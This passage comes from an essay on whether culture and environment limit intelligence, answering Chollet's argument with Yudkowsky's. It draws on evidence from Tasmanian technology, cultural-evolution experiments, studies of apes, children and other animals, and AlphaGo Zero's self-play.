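However, the evidence that Tasmanians lost skills is weaker than it looks. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) says that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined ochre, built waterproof shelters and learned long songs and stories, all of which were harder. Henrich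 describes their boats as crude rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues describe them as seaworthy canoes. One archaeologist suggested that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never learned to fish. But mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the separation, in which case the absence of those tools in Tasmania isn't evidence of loss.

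Henrich's model assumes that learners copy the best expert, but in small societies they often copy their parents. Henrich calculates that this would slow the process but leave the population threshold unchanged. His formula for this case, however, implies that children lose nothing when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as anyone else, half of all learners copy their parents, and skills vary as widely as before, the threshold for the complex skill would rise from about 1,700 people to about 2.8 million. Vaesen and colleagues report that in simulations the link between population size and skill disappears if everyone copies a parent or if everyone copies whatever is most common.

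*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) objects that the model requires implausibly high levels of skill. In the example above, the best of 4,000 people is about 6.5 standard deviations better than the average. If skill varied as height does, the best would be only about 3.6 standard deviations above it. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking population need not abandon a difficult tool. People can practise more, or keep using nets that catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, especially if there are fewer people to feed.

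### Testing the effect of numbers

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on ten Pacific island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted each society's fishing tools, and the tools' working parts, at about the time of European contact. Ridley gives two of their examples, a one-part stick for prying clams off a reef and a baited crab trap with 16 parts. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. A population 250 times as large had between five and six times as many kinds. The pattern was loose, though. Yap had 43 kinds and fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 and about 8,000.

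Mark Collard and his colleagues got a similar result in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Among 40 societies of farmers and herders, population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total parts. In *Tool use as adaptation*, the same team found that the risk of running out of food was a better predictor than population among North American hunter-gatherers. People who face more risk seem to make more specialized tools. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) also rejects Henrich's explanation, based on data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania.

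Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Six didn't support population size as the explanation, and the two that did were both of people who produced food. Even those two don't establish Henrich's mechanism. Larger societies also have more specialists, who can practise one craft full-time. Better tools can also feed more people, so the tools might have caused the population growth. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, from 2023, still calls the hypothesis "highly debated".

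Experiments avoid the question of whether larger groups or more complex tools came first. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes one in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues recruited 366 male students. In groups of 2 to 16, the students designed a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated virtual fishing net, and they could look at the work of others in their group. The researchers reported that larger groups were better at keeping and improving both skills. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

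*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and their colleagues varied how many people each learner could copy. The learners formed chains in which each generation taught the next, with either one teacher or five per learner. On difficult tasks such as tying complex knots, the chains with five teachers did much better. Kempe and Mesoudi also found an advantage for larger groups in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, which used jigsaw puzzles and 80 participants.

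An experiment with paper planes found the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew farther over the generations when learners could see one earlier person's planes, but not when they could see those of two or four people, perhaps because they had too much to remember. People working alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's planes. Paper planes are easy to test and adjust without help, whereas few people could work out a complex knot by themselves, so the benefit of learning from more people may depend on how hard the task is to learn alone.

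Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested the more basic claim that groups can achieve more than any individual. In the same amount of time, groups produced more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated person could. They did best when information was easy to get and the population was large but only partly connected. The participants' reasoning also contributed a good deal to the inventions, so they didn't come from copying and luck alone.

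### Improvement without understanding

The Yandruwandha probably didn't know about vitamin B1. In 2019 Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding how it works. They gave students a wheel that rolled down a sloping track and had a weight on each of its four spokes. The students could slide the weights in or out to make the wheel go faster. A wheel gains speed more easily if its weights are near the centre, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start.

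Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two arrangements. Over chains of five students, the wheels became much faster. The researchers then showed the students pairs of wheels and asked which would win. The later students had the fastest wheels but understood them no better than the first students did.

In other chains, students also passed on a written theory, but their understanding still didn't improve overall. The theories usually covered only one of the two principles. Students who inherited such a theory concentrated on that principle and learned less about the other.

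Part of a culture's knowledge can therefore be in its tools and habits without being in anyone's head. This strongly supports Chollet's claim that much human intelligence lies outside brains. But the wheel had only four adjustable weights and gave a clear result within seconds, so small random changes were quite likely to help. An aircraft engine has far more parts, and most random changes would make it worse. The experiment shows that people can improve a technology without understanding it, but it doesn't show that most technology came about that way.

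### Exceptional people

Chollet's other evidence that the environment is the bottleneck is that people with extraordinary IQs don't achieve equally extraordinary things.

One argument for his view is that several people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that once a culture has the necessary elements, someone is very likely to combine them.

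But Leibniz was hardly an average thinker. Suppose that a discovery requires the latest knowledge and an ability that one person in a million has. A country of 50 million would have about 50 people with that ability, and two of them might well make the discovery at about the same time. The discovery wouldn't depend on any one of them, but it would still require someone with their ability. Ogburn and Thomas themselves counted mental ability as a necessary factor alongside culture.

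Crivello argues that brains are the bottleneck at the frontier of knowledge, citing Albert Einstein. Many physicists in 1905 had better libraries, colleagues and jobs than Einstein, who worked in a Swiss patent office, yet he published special relativity. Einstein may not be the best example, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. A few famous cases also can't settle the question, because nobody counts the equally gifted people whose circumstances held them back.

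The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, provides better evidence because it started with children. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test and followed the high scorers for decades. Among participants in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning, the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific papers, than the bottom quarter. In a group who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, about 44 percent had doctorates by age 38, compared with one or two percent of the general population.

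If the environment limited these people as the paint booth limited Chollet's factory, differences in their scores at age 12 would not have mattered later. Part of the effect may come from context, because the children's homes had already influenced their scores, and high scores help people get into good universities. However, the researchers still found a difference among people with the same level of degree. Ability and circumstances seem to combine more like numbers multiplied together than like stages of a production line, where the slowest stage limits output.

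Chollet would point out that none of these people took over the world. He says that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring "proportionally" exceptional power, but he can't judge the proportion from IQ, which only ranks people.

Yudkowsky raises a more general objection by comparing people to cars of the same model, and his reply for MIRI supports it with an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would hardly ever favour the combination. Complex mental machinery must therefore be common to the whole species, and Einstein cannot have had much that others lacked.

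He then imagines a world in which a brain 100 times the size of John von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could achieve extraordinary things. Von Neumann, a mathematician whose speed of thought astonished his colleagues, would have been exactly as impressive in that world as he was in ours, so we can't tell from his career whether we live in it. This is a good reply to Chollet, but it also means that von Neumann's career is no evidence that the larger, faster brain could achieve so much.

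Yudkowsky also doubts that human brains combine very well. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. But a crowd choosing moves together is different from a culture. Kasparov himself drew on culture when he studied a large body of recorded chess, and without that study he would probably have lost to any serious club player.

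### Culture as a limit and as a store

If ability is something like brain multiplied by culture, we cannot say what share comes from each, but we can still ask how culture affects a newcomer. Chollet sees it mainly as a limit, since each of us can do only what our own time makes possible. However clever Burke and Wills were, they could not invent in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

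But people can often learn something much faster than their culture discovered it. Calculus depended on about two thousand years of mathematics, and many teenagers now learn its basics in a year because others have already worked them out. What limits learners is then partly how much they can take in. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, or some 22,000 books, while the largest libraries have tens of millions. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start from nothing, whereas a machine could copy what another had learned. AI models already train on thousands of times more text than a person could read.

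A learner with a larger memory and more time could therefore combine knowledge that no single person has ever had. It would still depend on culture, but a better architecture would let it learn more from the same culture. How much more depends partly on what recorded knowledge leaves out. Some skills exist only in what people do, and Derex's students passed on good wheel designs without being able to explain why they worked. A machine that had read every book in Melbourne in 1860 would probably not have known how to prepare nardoo. It would have had to learn from the Yandruwandha or run its own trials.

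## Would the same argument have limited apes and other animals?

Other animals also depend on their context. A young chimpanzee needs its mother for years, hands that can grip branches, and a forest with food. If this kind of dependence stopped minds from becoming much more intelligent, it should have limited the apes that became human.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky repeatedly objects that Chollet's arguments would apply equally to other animals. When Chollet writes that the environment will always limit an individual intelligence, Yudkowsky answers that this is true of mice too, and that humans still became much smarter than mice. He asks why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon. He answers two of Chollet's smaller arguments in the same way. Chollet thinks that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating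 them, but Yudkowsky replies that this would also imply that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chollet also suggests that people with very high IQs are more prone to some mental illnesses. Yudkowsky would expect exceptionally clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, although chimpanzees are nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence.

### What the objection proves

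The animal objection has five steps:

1. The intelligence of chimpanzees, mice and octopuses depends on their bodies, their surroundings and, in many species, their group.
2. Suppose that such dependence is enough to stop any new kind of mind from greatly exceeding the minds that already exist.
3. Then the ancestors of humans, who depended on their context as other apes did, could not have had descendants far more capable than chimpanzees.
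4. They did have such descendants.
5. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

Philosophers say that a premise "proves too much" when it leads to a conclusion we know is false. The objection shows that dependence on environment and culture doesn't by itself set a ceiling near the level of existing minds. There could still be a ceiling slightly above human level, for some reason that applies to people but did not apply to earlier apes. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who believes in such a ceiling has to give the reason.

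Someone who claims only that intelligence grows slowly could also accept all five steps. Humans and chimpanzees last had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and people have been launching rockets into space for less than a century.

Chollet could also question what step 4 shows. He holds that mind, body and environment have to develop together, and human evolution looks like an example. Our ancestors acquired more skilful hands, better tools, fire and eventually speech while their brains were growing. They might have surpassed other apes because their context improved. To find out how much the brain contributed, we would have to give an ape a human context and see what happened.

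### Apes raised in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a seven-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home in Florida. For nine months they raised her with their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived, and tried to treat the two alike. At first Gua was ahead in many ways, such as learning sooner than Donald to obey simple requests and eat with a spoon. By the end she responded to nearly a hundred spoken phrases, only slightly fewer than he did. But she never tried to say a word, while Donald had begun to copy the barks she made when she wanted food.

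The experiment lasted only nine months, and even Donald could barely talk when it ended. Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted a newborn chimpanzee called Viki in 1947 and kept her for over six years. They tried hard to teach her to speak, at first by moving her lips with their hands. She learned to whisper about four words, including "mama" and "cup". On tasks that required no language, such as copying actions, she did about as well as young children.

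Speech is an unfair test of a chimpanzee's mind, because chimpanzees have little control over their voices. Later researchers used hand signs or boards of symbols instead. Their most successful animal was Kanzi, a bonobo (a species as closely related to us as chimpanzees are). As an infant, he learned to use symbols while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. He also learned to understand a good deal of spoken English without formal lessons.

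In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published a comparison of Kanzi, who was eight, with Alia, a two-year-old girl. They gave each 660 spoken requests, many odd enough that neither could have learned the response by habit. In most trials the speaker was out of sight, so neither could get the answer from a glance or gesture. Kanzi carried out 72 percent of the requests correctly and Alia 66 percent.

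Kanzi and Alia had similar total scores but differed in their grasp of grammar. The linguist Robert Truswell later looked at the requests that joined two objects with "and", as in "the milk and the lighter". Alia got 68 percent of these right and Kanzi only 22 percent, often because he dealt with just one of the objects. The two were also at different points in their development when they were compared. Children of Alia's age soon start speaking in full sentences. Kanzi lived to 44, but most of his own messages remained requests of one or two symbols.

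The apes gained from their human context, since no wild bonobo understands English, but they gained only a small part of what a child does from the same surroundings. The comparison is imperfect because the apes kept their own bodies, very few animals took part, and nobody can treat a chimpanzee exactly like a child. Still, these cases are the closest we have to an experiment that holds context steady and varies the architecture. The architecture made a large difference, and the brain was the limiting factor for Gua, Viki and Kanzi.

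### The same tests for children and apes

A few home-raised apes can't show which abilities differ between the species. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and had grown up in close contact with people. The tasks covered both the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or comparing quantities, and the social world, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

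Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of human intelligence. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better than apes on both kinds of task. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from others, then at some age before schooling, children should be ahead only on the social tasks. They call this second idea the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

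| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Keeping track of a reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were ahead on five of the six social tasks. The largest gap was in learning by watching, the skill cumulative culture depends on most. But the tie on the physical tasks doesn't mean that the two species have equal physical intelligence. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as saying that the researchers had picked an age when children's physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A few years later the children would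 have been far ahead on both kinds of task, and the study can't show how much of that later lead would come from teaching.

Herrmann and colleagues also found that the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes. They accept that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The tests might also have favoured the children because humans designed and ran them. The researchers reply that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and that boldness was unrelated to scores on the social tasks.

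The tests may also be too coarse to measure differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's, and got largely similar results to those for apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for ravens, using tasks from the same collection. If such different animals get similar scores, equal scores are weak evidence that two species are equally intelligent. The gap in learning by watching, however, is too wide to dismiss this way.

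Another experiment tested whether learners could build one solution on top of another. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Sliding a door opened the first stage. Pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still. Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each, and only one of the 33 animals reached the third stage. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

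The children worked on the box together. They told each other which button to push, copied each other's moves and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave food away. Every child who reached the last stage had received some such help or had done a lot of copying. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were critical to the children's success.

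That conclusion went beyond the evidence, because the experiment never tested children by themselves. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* describes a later experiment in which children reached the last stage without any help, so a single child could solve the box. The box also had buttons and a dial, which children in a Scottish nursery have probably seen before. The difference between the species remains, but some of it must come from individual problem-solving or from experience with gadgets. The children were also working for stickers and the animals for food. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been as easy-going about candy.

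Chimpanzees may also be reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box and then let them watch a better one. Only a small minority switched. When they made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees who could watch a skilled companion switched. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found that most children aged three to five switched to a better method after seeing it.

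### Larger brains

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If brain size explains part of the difference in ability, it should also predict how well other species solve problems.

The largest test of this idea, *The Evolution of Self-Control* by MacLean, Hare and colleagues, covered 567 animals from 36 species. It used two tasks in which the animal has to resist an obvious mistake. In one, an animal that has repeatedly found food in one container sees a person move the food to another, and has to search the new one. In the other, food lies inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to go round to an open end instead of bumping into the side. Of the anatomical measures, absolute brain volume best predicted performance. Among primates it accounted for between 55 and 68 percent of the variation between species, depending on the task. Brain size relative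 to body size was a much worse predictor.

In a similar study, *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016), Sarah Benson-Amram and her colleagues gave a puzzle box to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. Species with large brains *relative* to their bodies were more successful. Both studies found that brain size matters, but they differ on how to measure it. Both also found that species living in larger groups did no better, which is a problem for the theory that a complicated social life drove the evolution of intelligence.

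There are many exceptions. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study by MacLean and colleagues but the lowest score on the container task. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* shows that birds with far smaller brains can match apes on the cylinder task. According to *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, cats can match apes too, and apparatus size matters more than brain size. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the container task. This task therefore can't tell us much about the effect of a bigger brain in other animals.

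Size is therefore only a rough guide to architecture, and birds seem to achieve more with smaller brains. That is also evidence against a ceiling, because it means a better design can make up for a smaller brain. But none of the animals had human-level abilities, so we can't confidently extend the trend beyond them.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues from evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a larger brain only if the benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and he infers that each addition must have brought increasing returns as the brain's "software" improved. But part of that increase may have come from context. Cooking and better tools would have made it easier to get enough food to support a large brain, and a growing culture would have given that brain more to learn.

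### Is the human advantage mostly cultural?

The best reply to the animal objection is that our brains may not be much better than an ape's. An online essay, *How Smart Are Humans?*, considers the possibility that people are born with an ability for complex language that no other animal has, but are otherwise only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Because language lets each generation build on what the last one learned, a modest difference in brains could, over thousands of years, lead to the difference between fishing for termites with sticks and building rockets. The essay suggests that orangutans with language might in time outcompete humans without it.

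If this is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a misleading guide to what better brains can do. An animal can acquire language only once, so the next improvement in architecture might bring a much smaller gain. The essay concludes that we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", though it presents this as speculation.

Much of this reply is plausible. Burke and Wills had human brains and still starved in a place where other people lived well. Herrmann and colleagues, who think evolution gave humans special abilities, also write that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. A person who had never had any company might not look very impressive compared with a chimpanzee.

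But an ape in a human home is surrounded by people, tools and language, and it still doesn't become a member of the culture. Whatever allows a child to absorb all this is part of the child's architecture. One reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* made this point by writing that communication takes place "in the brain not the kidneys". On this view, the reply is consistent with the animal objection and only identifies the part of our architecture that made the difference.

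Deaf children in Nicaragua also provide evidence for this. Before the late 1970s, most of them grew up apart from one another, with no sign language and only homemade gestures to use with their families. When new schools in Managua brought them together, their gestures began to develop into a shared language, though nobody taught them one. Younger children who arrived later made its grammar more regular and more complex. These children otherwise had a human upbringing, so their case doesn't show what a human could do with no culture at all. But they lacked a shared language, the most important part of culture according to the essay, and they created one. No group of apes has done anything similar, even with human teachers.

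Closely related species can also evolve different capacities to learn. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared the two in zoos, where they lived under similar conditions, and found that the Sumatran animals solved problems better. The researchers think that generations of learning from others favoured brains that were better at every kind of learning, which would mean that culture and the brain's architecture influenced each other.

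*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* tests whether accumulation needs a special brain or might follow from passing behaviour on, whatever the learner's abilities. Baboons saw a pattern of squares light up on a screen and had to touch the same squares from memory. The pattern one baboon produced, mistakes included, became the pattern the next had to copy. Over a dozen rounds, the patterns became more regular and the baboons made fewer mistakes. So behaviour passed along a chain can improve without human intelligence. However, a computer passed the patterns on. In the wild, the baboons would have had to do this themselves, by paying attention to one another and copying accurately.

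The cultural reply therefore doesn't show that intelligence has the limit Chollet proposed. If anything, it suggests that a small change in architecture can have enormous effects once culture multiplies them. There is still doubt about whether such a change could happen twice. Another reader of the essay argues that our version of the decisive ability is probably primitive, because our ancestors would have begun their rapid progress sooner if they had been much better at it. That is a reasonable guess, since the first species to reach a threshold is unlikely to be far past it, but we can't infer from it how much a better version would achieve.

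### What animals learn from others

Improving the context can raise an animal's performance without any change to its brain. Captive orangutans are more curious and use tools more readily than wild ones, which tend to avoid or ignore unfamiliar objects. In 2017 Laura Damerius and her colleagues gave a problem to 103 captive orangutans with different upbringings and found that the best predictor of success was how interested each animal was in people. Contact with humans may have made the orangutans more inclined to explore, or the bolder ones may have been better at problems to begin with.

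Two experiments from 2024 give clearer evidence, because the researchers first checked what the animals could do without help. Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None of the chimpanzees managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to use the machine.

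Alice Bridges and her colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees, whose brains have at most about a million neurons. A bee had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach a drop of sugar water in a box. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days without a demonstrator never opened it. Even training demonstrators was hard, and the researchers succeeded only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. But when untrained bees could accompany a demonstrator, 5 out of 15 learned the whole sequence without ever getting a reward for the first step.

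These results support the dependence claim. What a chimpanzee or a bee can achieve depends partly on what others around it already know, just as Chollet says of people. The results also weaken the old idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented alone. But in both experiments, human trainers introduced the new skill. The animals could then spread it, and neither experiment tested whether they could improve it.

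It is uncertain whether any wild animals build up techniques in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports primatologist Christophe Boesch's view that chimpanzees developed their more complicated techniques this way, such as cracking nuts and extracting honey from underground nests. He infers this by comparing communities, since nobody saw it happen. Even if he is right, chimpanzees have accumulated very little compared with people. This huge gap seems to have resulted from a difference of degree in the ability to learn from others.

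### Octopuses

Octopuses show how much intelligence an animal can have with almost no culture. Most species live for only a year or two. The mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young, and the survivors spend most of their lives alone. Yet octopuses can learn to find their way through mazes and unscrew jars, and some carry coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later.

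Chollet writes that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in the problem of being an octopus. That may be true, but its ancestors never had to open screw-top jars. If an octopus can learn to open one in a laboratory, a mind can solve new problems without teachers or traditions. Human children need both, but that doesn't mean every intelligent mind does.

Octopuses don't show that a solitary mind could achieve very much. Everything an octopus learns is lost when it dies, and no octopus has a technology. We can't tell whether the cause is their short lives, their solitary habits or their brains, which are very different from ours. They might also be less isolated than they seem. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn which of two coloured balls to attack by watching another octopus choose, although other scientists have questioned the result. A long-lived,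 sociable octopus would be a much better test, but no such animal exists.

### Can species be ranked at all?

Step 4 of the animal objection assumes that humans have far surpassed other animals. Someone who shares Kelly's view that there is no ladder of intelligence might deny that this claim means anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful version of this position. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But there are so many possible goals and environments that any single score has to weight some more heavily than others, and they argue that no choice of weights is the right one. People are good at language, for example, but they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

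Suppose we combine the results of two of Herrmann and colleagues' tasks into one score, with a weight of $w$ on using a stick and $1-w$ on learning by watching. A child's score is $0.23w + 0.86(1-w)$ and a chimpanzee's is $0.74w + 0.10(1-w)$. The child scores higher if $w$ is below about 0.6 and the chimpanzee scores higher if it is above, but the data don't determine which weight to use.

The choice doesn't always matter so much. On the same 16 tasks, the chimpanzees scored higher than the orangutans on 14 and were only two percentage points behind on the other two. Almost any set of weights would put the chimpanzees ahead. (They were also older on average, which may have helped them.)

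In the blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength. A boxer and a weightlifter may each be stronger in some ways, so it can be pointless to ask which is stronger overall, but both are stronger than somebody's grandmother. Words like "strength" and "intelligence" are useful because the abilities they cover tend to go together. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between American students' verbal and mathematical scores on a university entrance test, and one of 0.76 between the strength of people's left and right hands.

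Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that correlations within one species needn't hold for other kinds of mind. An IQ test may be a fair guide to a person's other abilities but not to a language model's. But there is some evidence that abilities also correlate across species. In the study by MacLean and colleagues, species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. Field researchers had also more often seen the high-scoring primates invent new behaviour, use tools, learn from others and deceive them. This suggests that animals' abilities are related but don't amount to a single quantity.

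The animal objection depends only on a practical difference between humans and other animals. Yudkowsky says we can call the gap something other than intelligence if we prefer, because humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny such differences. They accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, and their argument is about attempts to reduce all such comparisons to one number.

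On their view, intelligence has no single scale, so context can't set a single limit on it, and a limit on each ability would need a separate argument. An intelligence explosion can't be exponential growth in one quantity either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point themselves, noting that a graph of exploding intelligence needs something on its vertical axis. Good's forecast could survive as a narrower claim about how good machines become at designing machines. A machine might excel at that skill while remaining worse than a child at something else.

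## Can AI systems go beyond the human culture they learn from?

Machines allow a more direct test of the ceiling claim than apes or children do, because engineers can train the same network on different material or withhold human knowledge from it altogether. If culture sets the limit, a program that learns a game from people should stop at about their level, and a program that has never seen human play should be worse than people who draw on centuries of study.

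### AlphaGo Zero

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had started by learning from thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, which used no human games and learned entirely by playing against itself.

The program combines a neural network with a search. For any position on the board, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. The search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead before it chooses. Because it looks ahead, it plays better than the network could alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to learn from. For each position in a finished game, training adjusts the network to reduce

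$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

Here $v$ is the result the network predicted and $z$ is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. $p_a$ is the probability the network gave to move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search spent on that move. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games for the network to learn from.

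The program began by moving at random. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver's technical paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, reports about five million practice games. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives a larger version, trained for 40 days, an Elo rating of almost 5,200, compared with about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player. A lead of 1,500 points means the weaker player wins roughly one game in 5,600, though ratings for people and programs are only loosely comparable.

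DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. With the same architecture, self-play produced a stronger player than training on human games did.

Yudkowsky emphasized this result in his reply for MIRI, published two months later. Human knowledge of Go is recorded in a huge number of past games, and every master grows up learning from them. He argues that not even von Neumann could have reinvented all this knowledge alone and then beaten the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. We therefore can't infer the limits of intellectual power from the most any human has achieved. Chollet's claim that one AI could not build a greater one also seems to assume that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization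 has. Yudkowsky points out that chess programs had already disproved that assumption as a general rule.

If the ceiling is what human culture has achieved, the ceiling claim is false for Go. The dependence claim still holds, since AlphaGo Zero needed rules, a simulated board and a lot of practice. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games, less than 2 percent of the number AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

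### Does self-play work outside games?

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are complete and exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Every game ends, a program can tell at once who won, and losing does no harm. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play about 19 practice games a second, but a doctor or a diplomat can't practise like this.

Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported the same hope for any field that computers can simulate well. DeepMind's AlphaFold later succeeded with proteins, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades, not from self-play.

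David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, later acknowledged the difficulty. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write that programs of this kind mastered poker, chess and complex video games, but never made the leap from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. (Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score.)

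Self-play can also leave weaknesses that no opponent in training exposes. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top Go program that had also learned by self-play. He won by slowly encircling its stones, a strategy he and his colleagues had found by using another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses. So a system can be far above human level in ordinary play and still lose to a person in unusual positions.

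Yudkowsky doubts there is a sharp boundary between Go and everything else. He asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass people at reasoning or scientific investigation as AlphaGo Zero surpassed them at Go. Human civilization also taught itself, he says, since it didn't learn from aliens. But civilization tested its ideas against the natural world, often slowly. An AGI Zero would need something that could judge a scientific theory as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and Wolpert and Macready's theorem about self-play doesn't support either side, because it concerns averages over all possible games.

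### Models as cultural technologies

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start with a large part of everything people have written. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should compare these models to print, libraries and markets rather than to minds. A price summarizes a great deal about how people make and use a product, and buyers can act on it without knowing the details. Similarly, a model summarizes a vast body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

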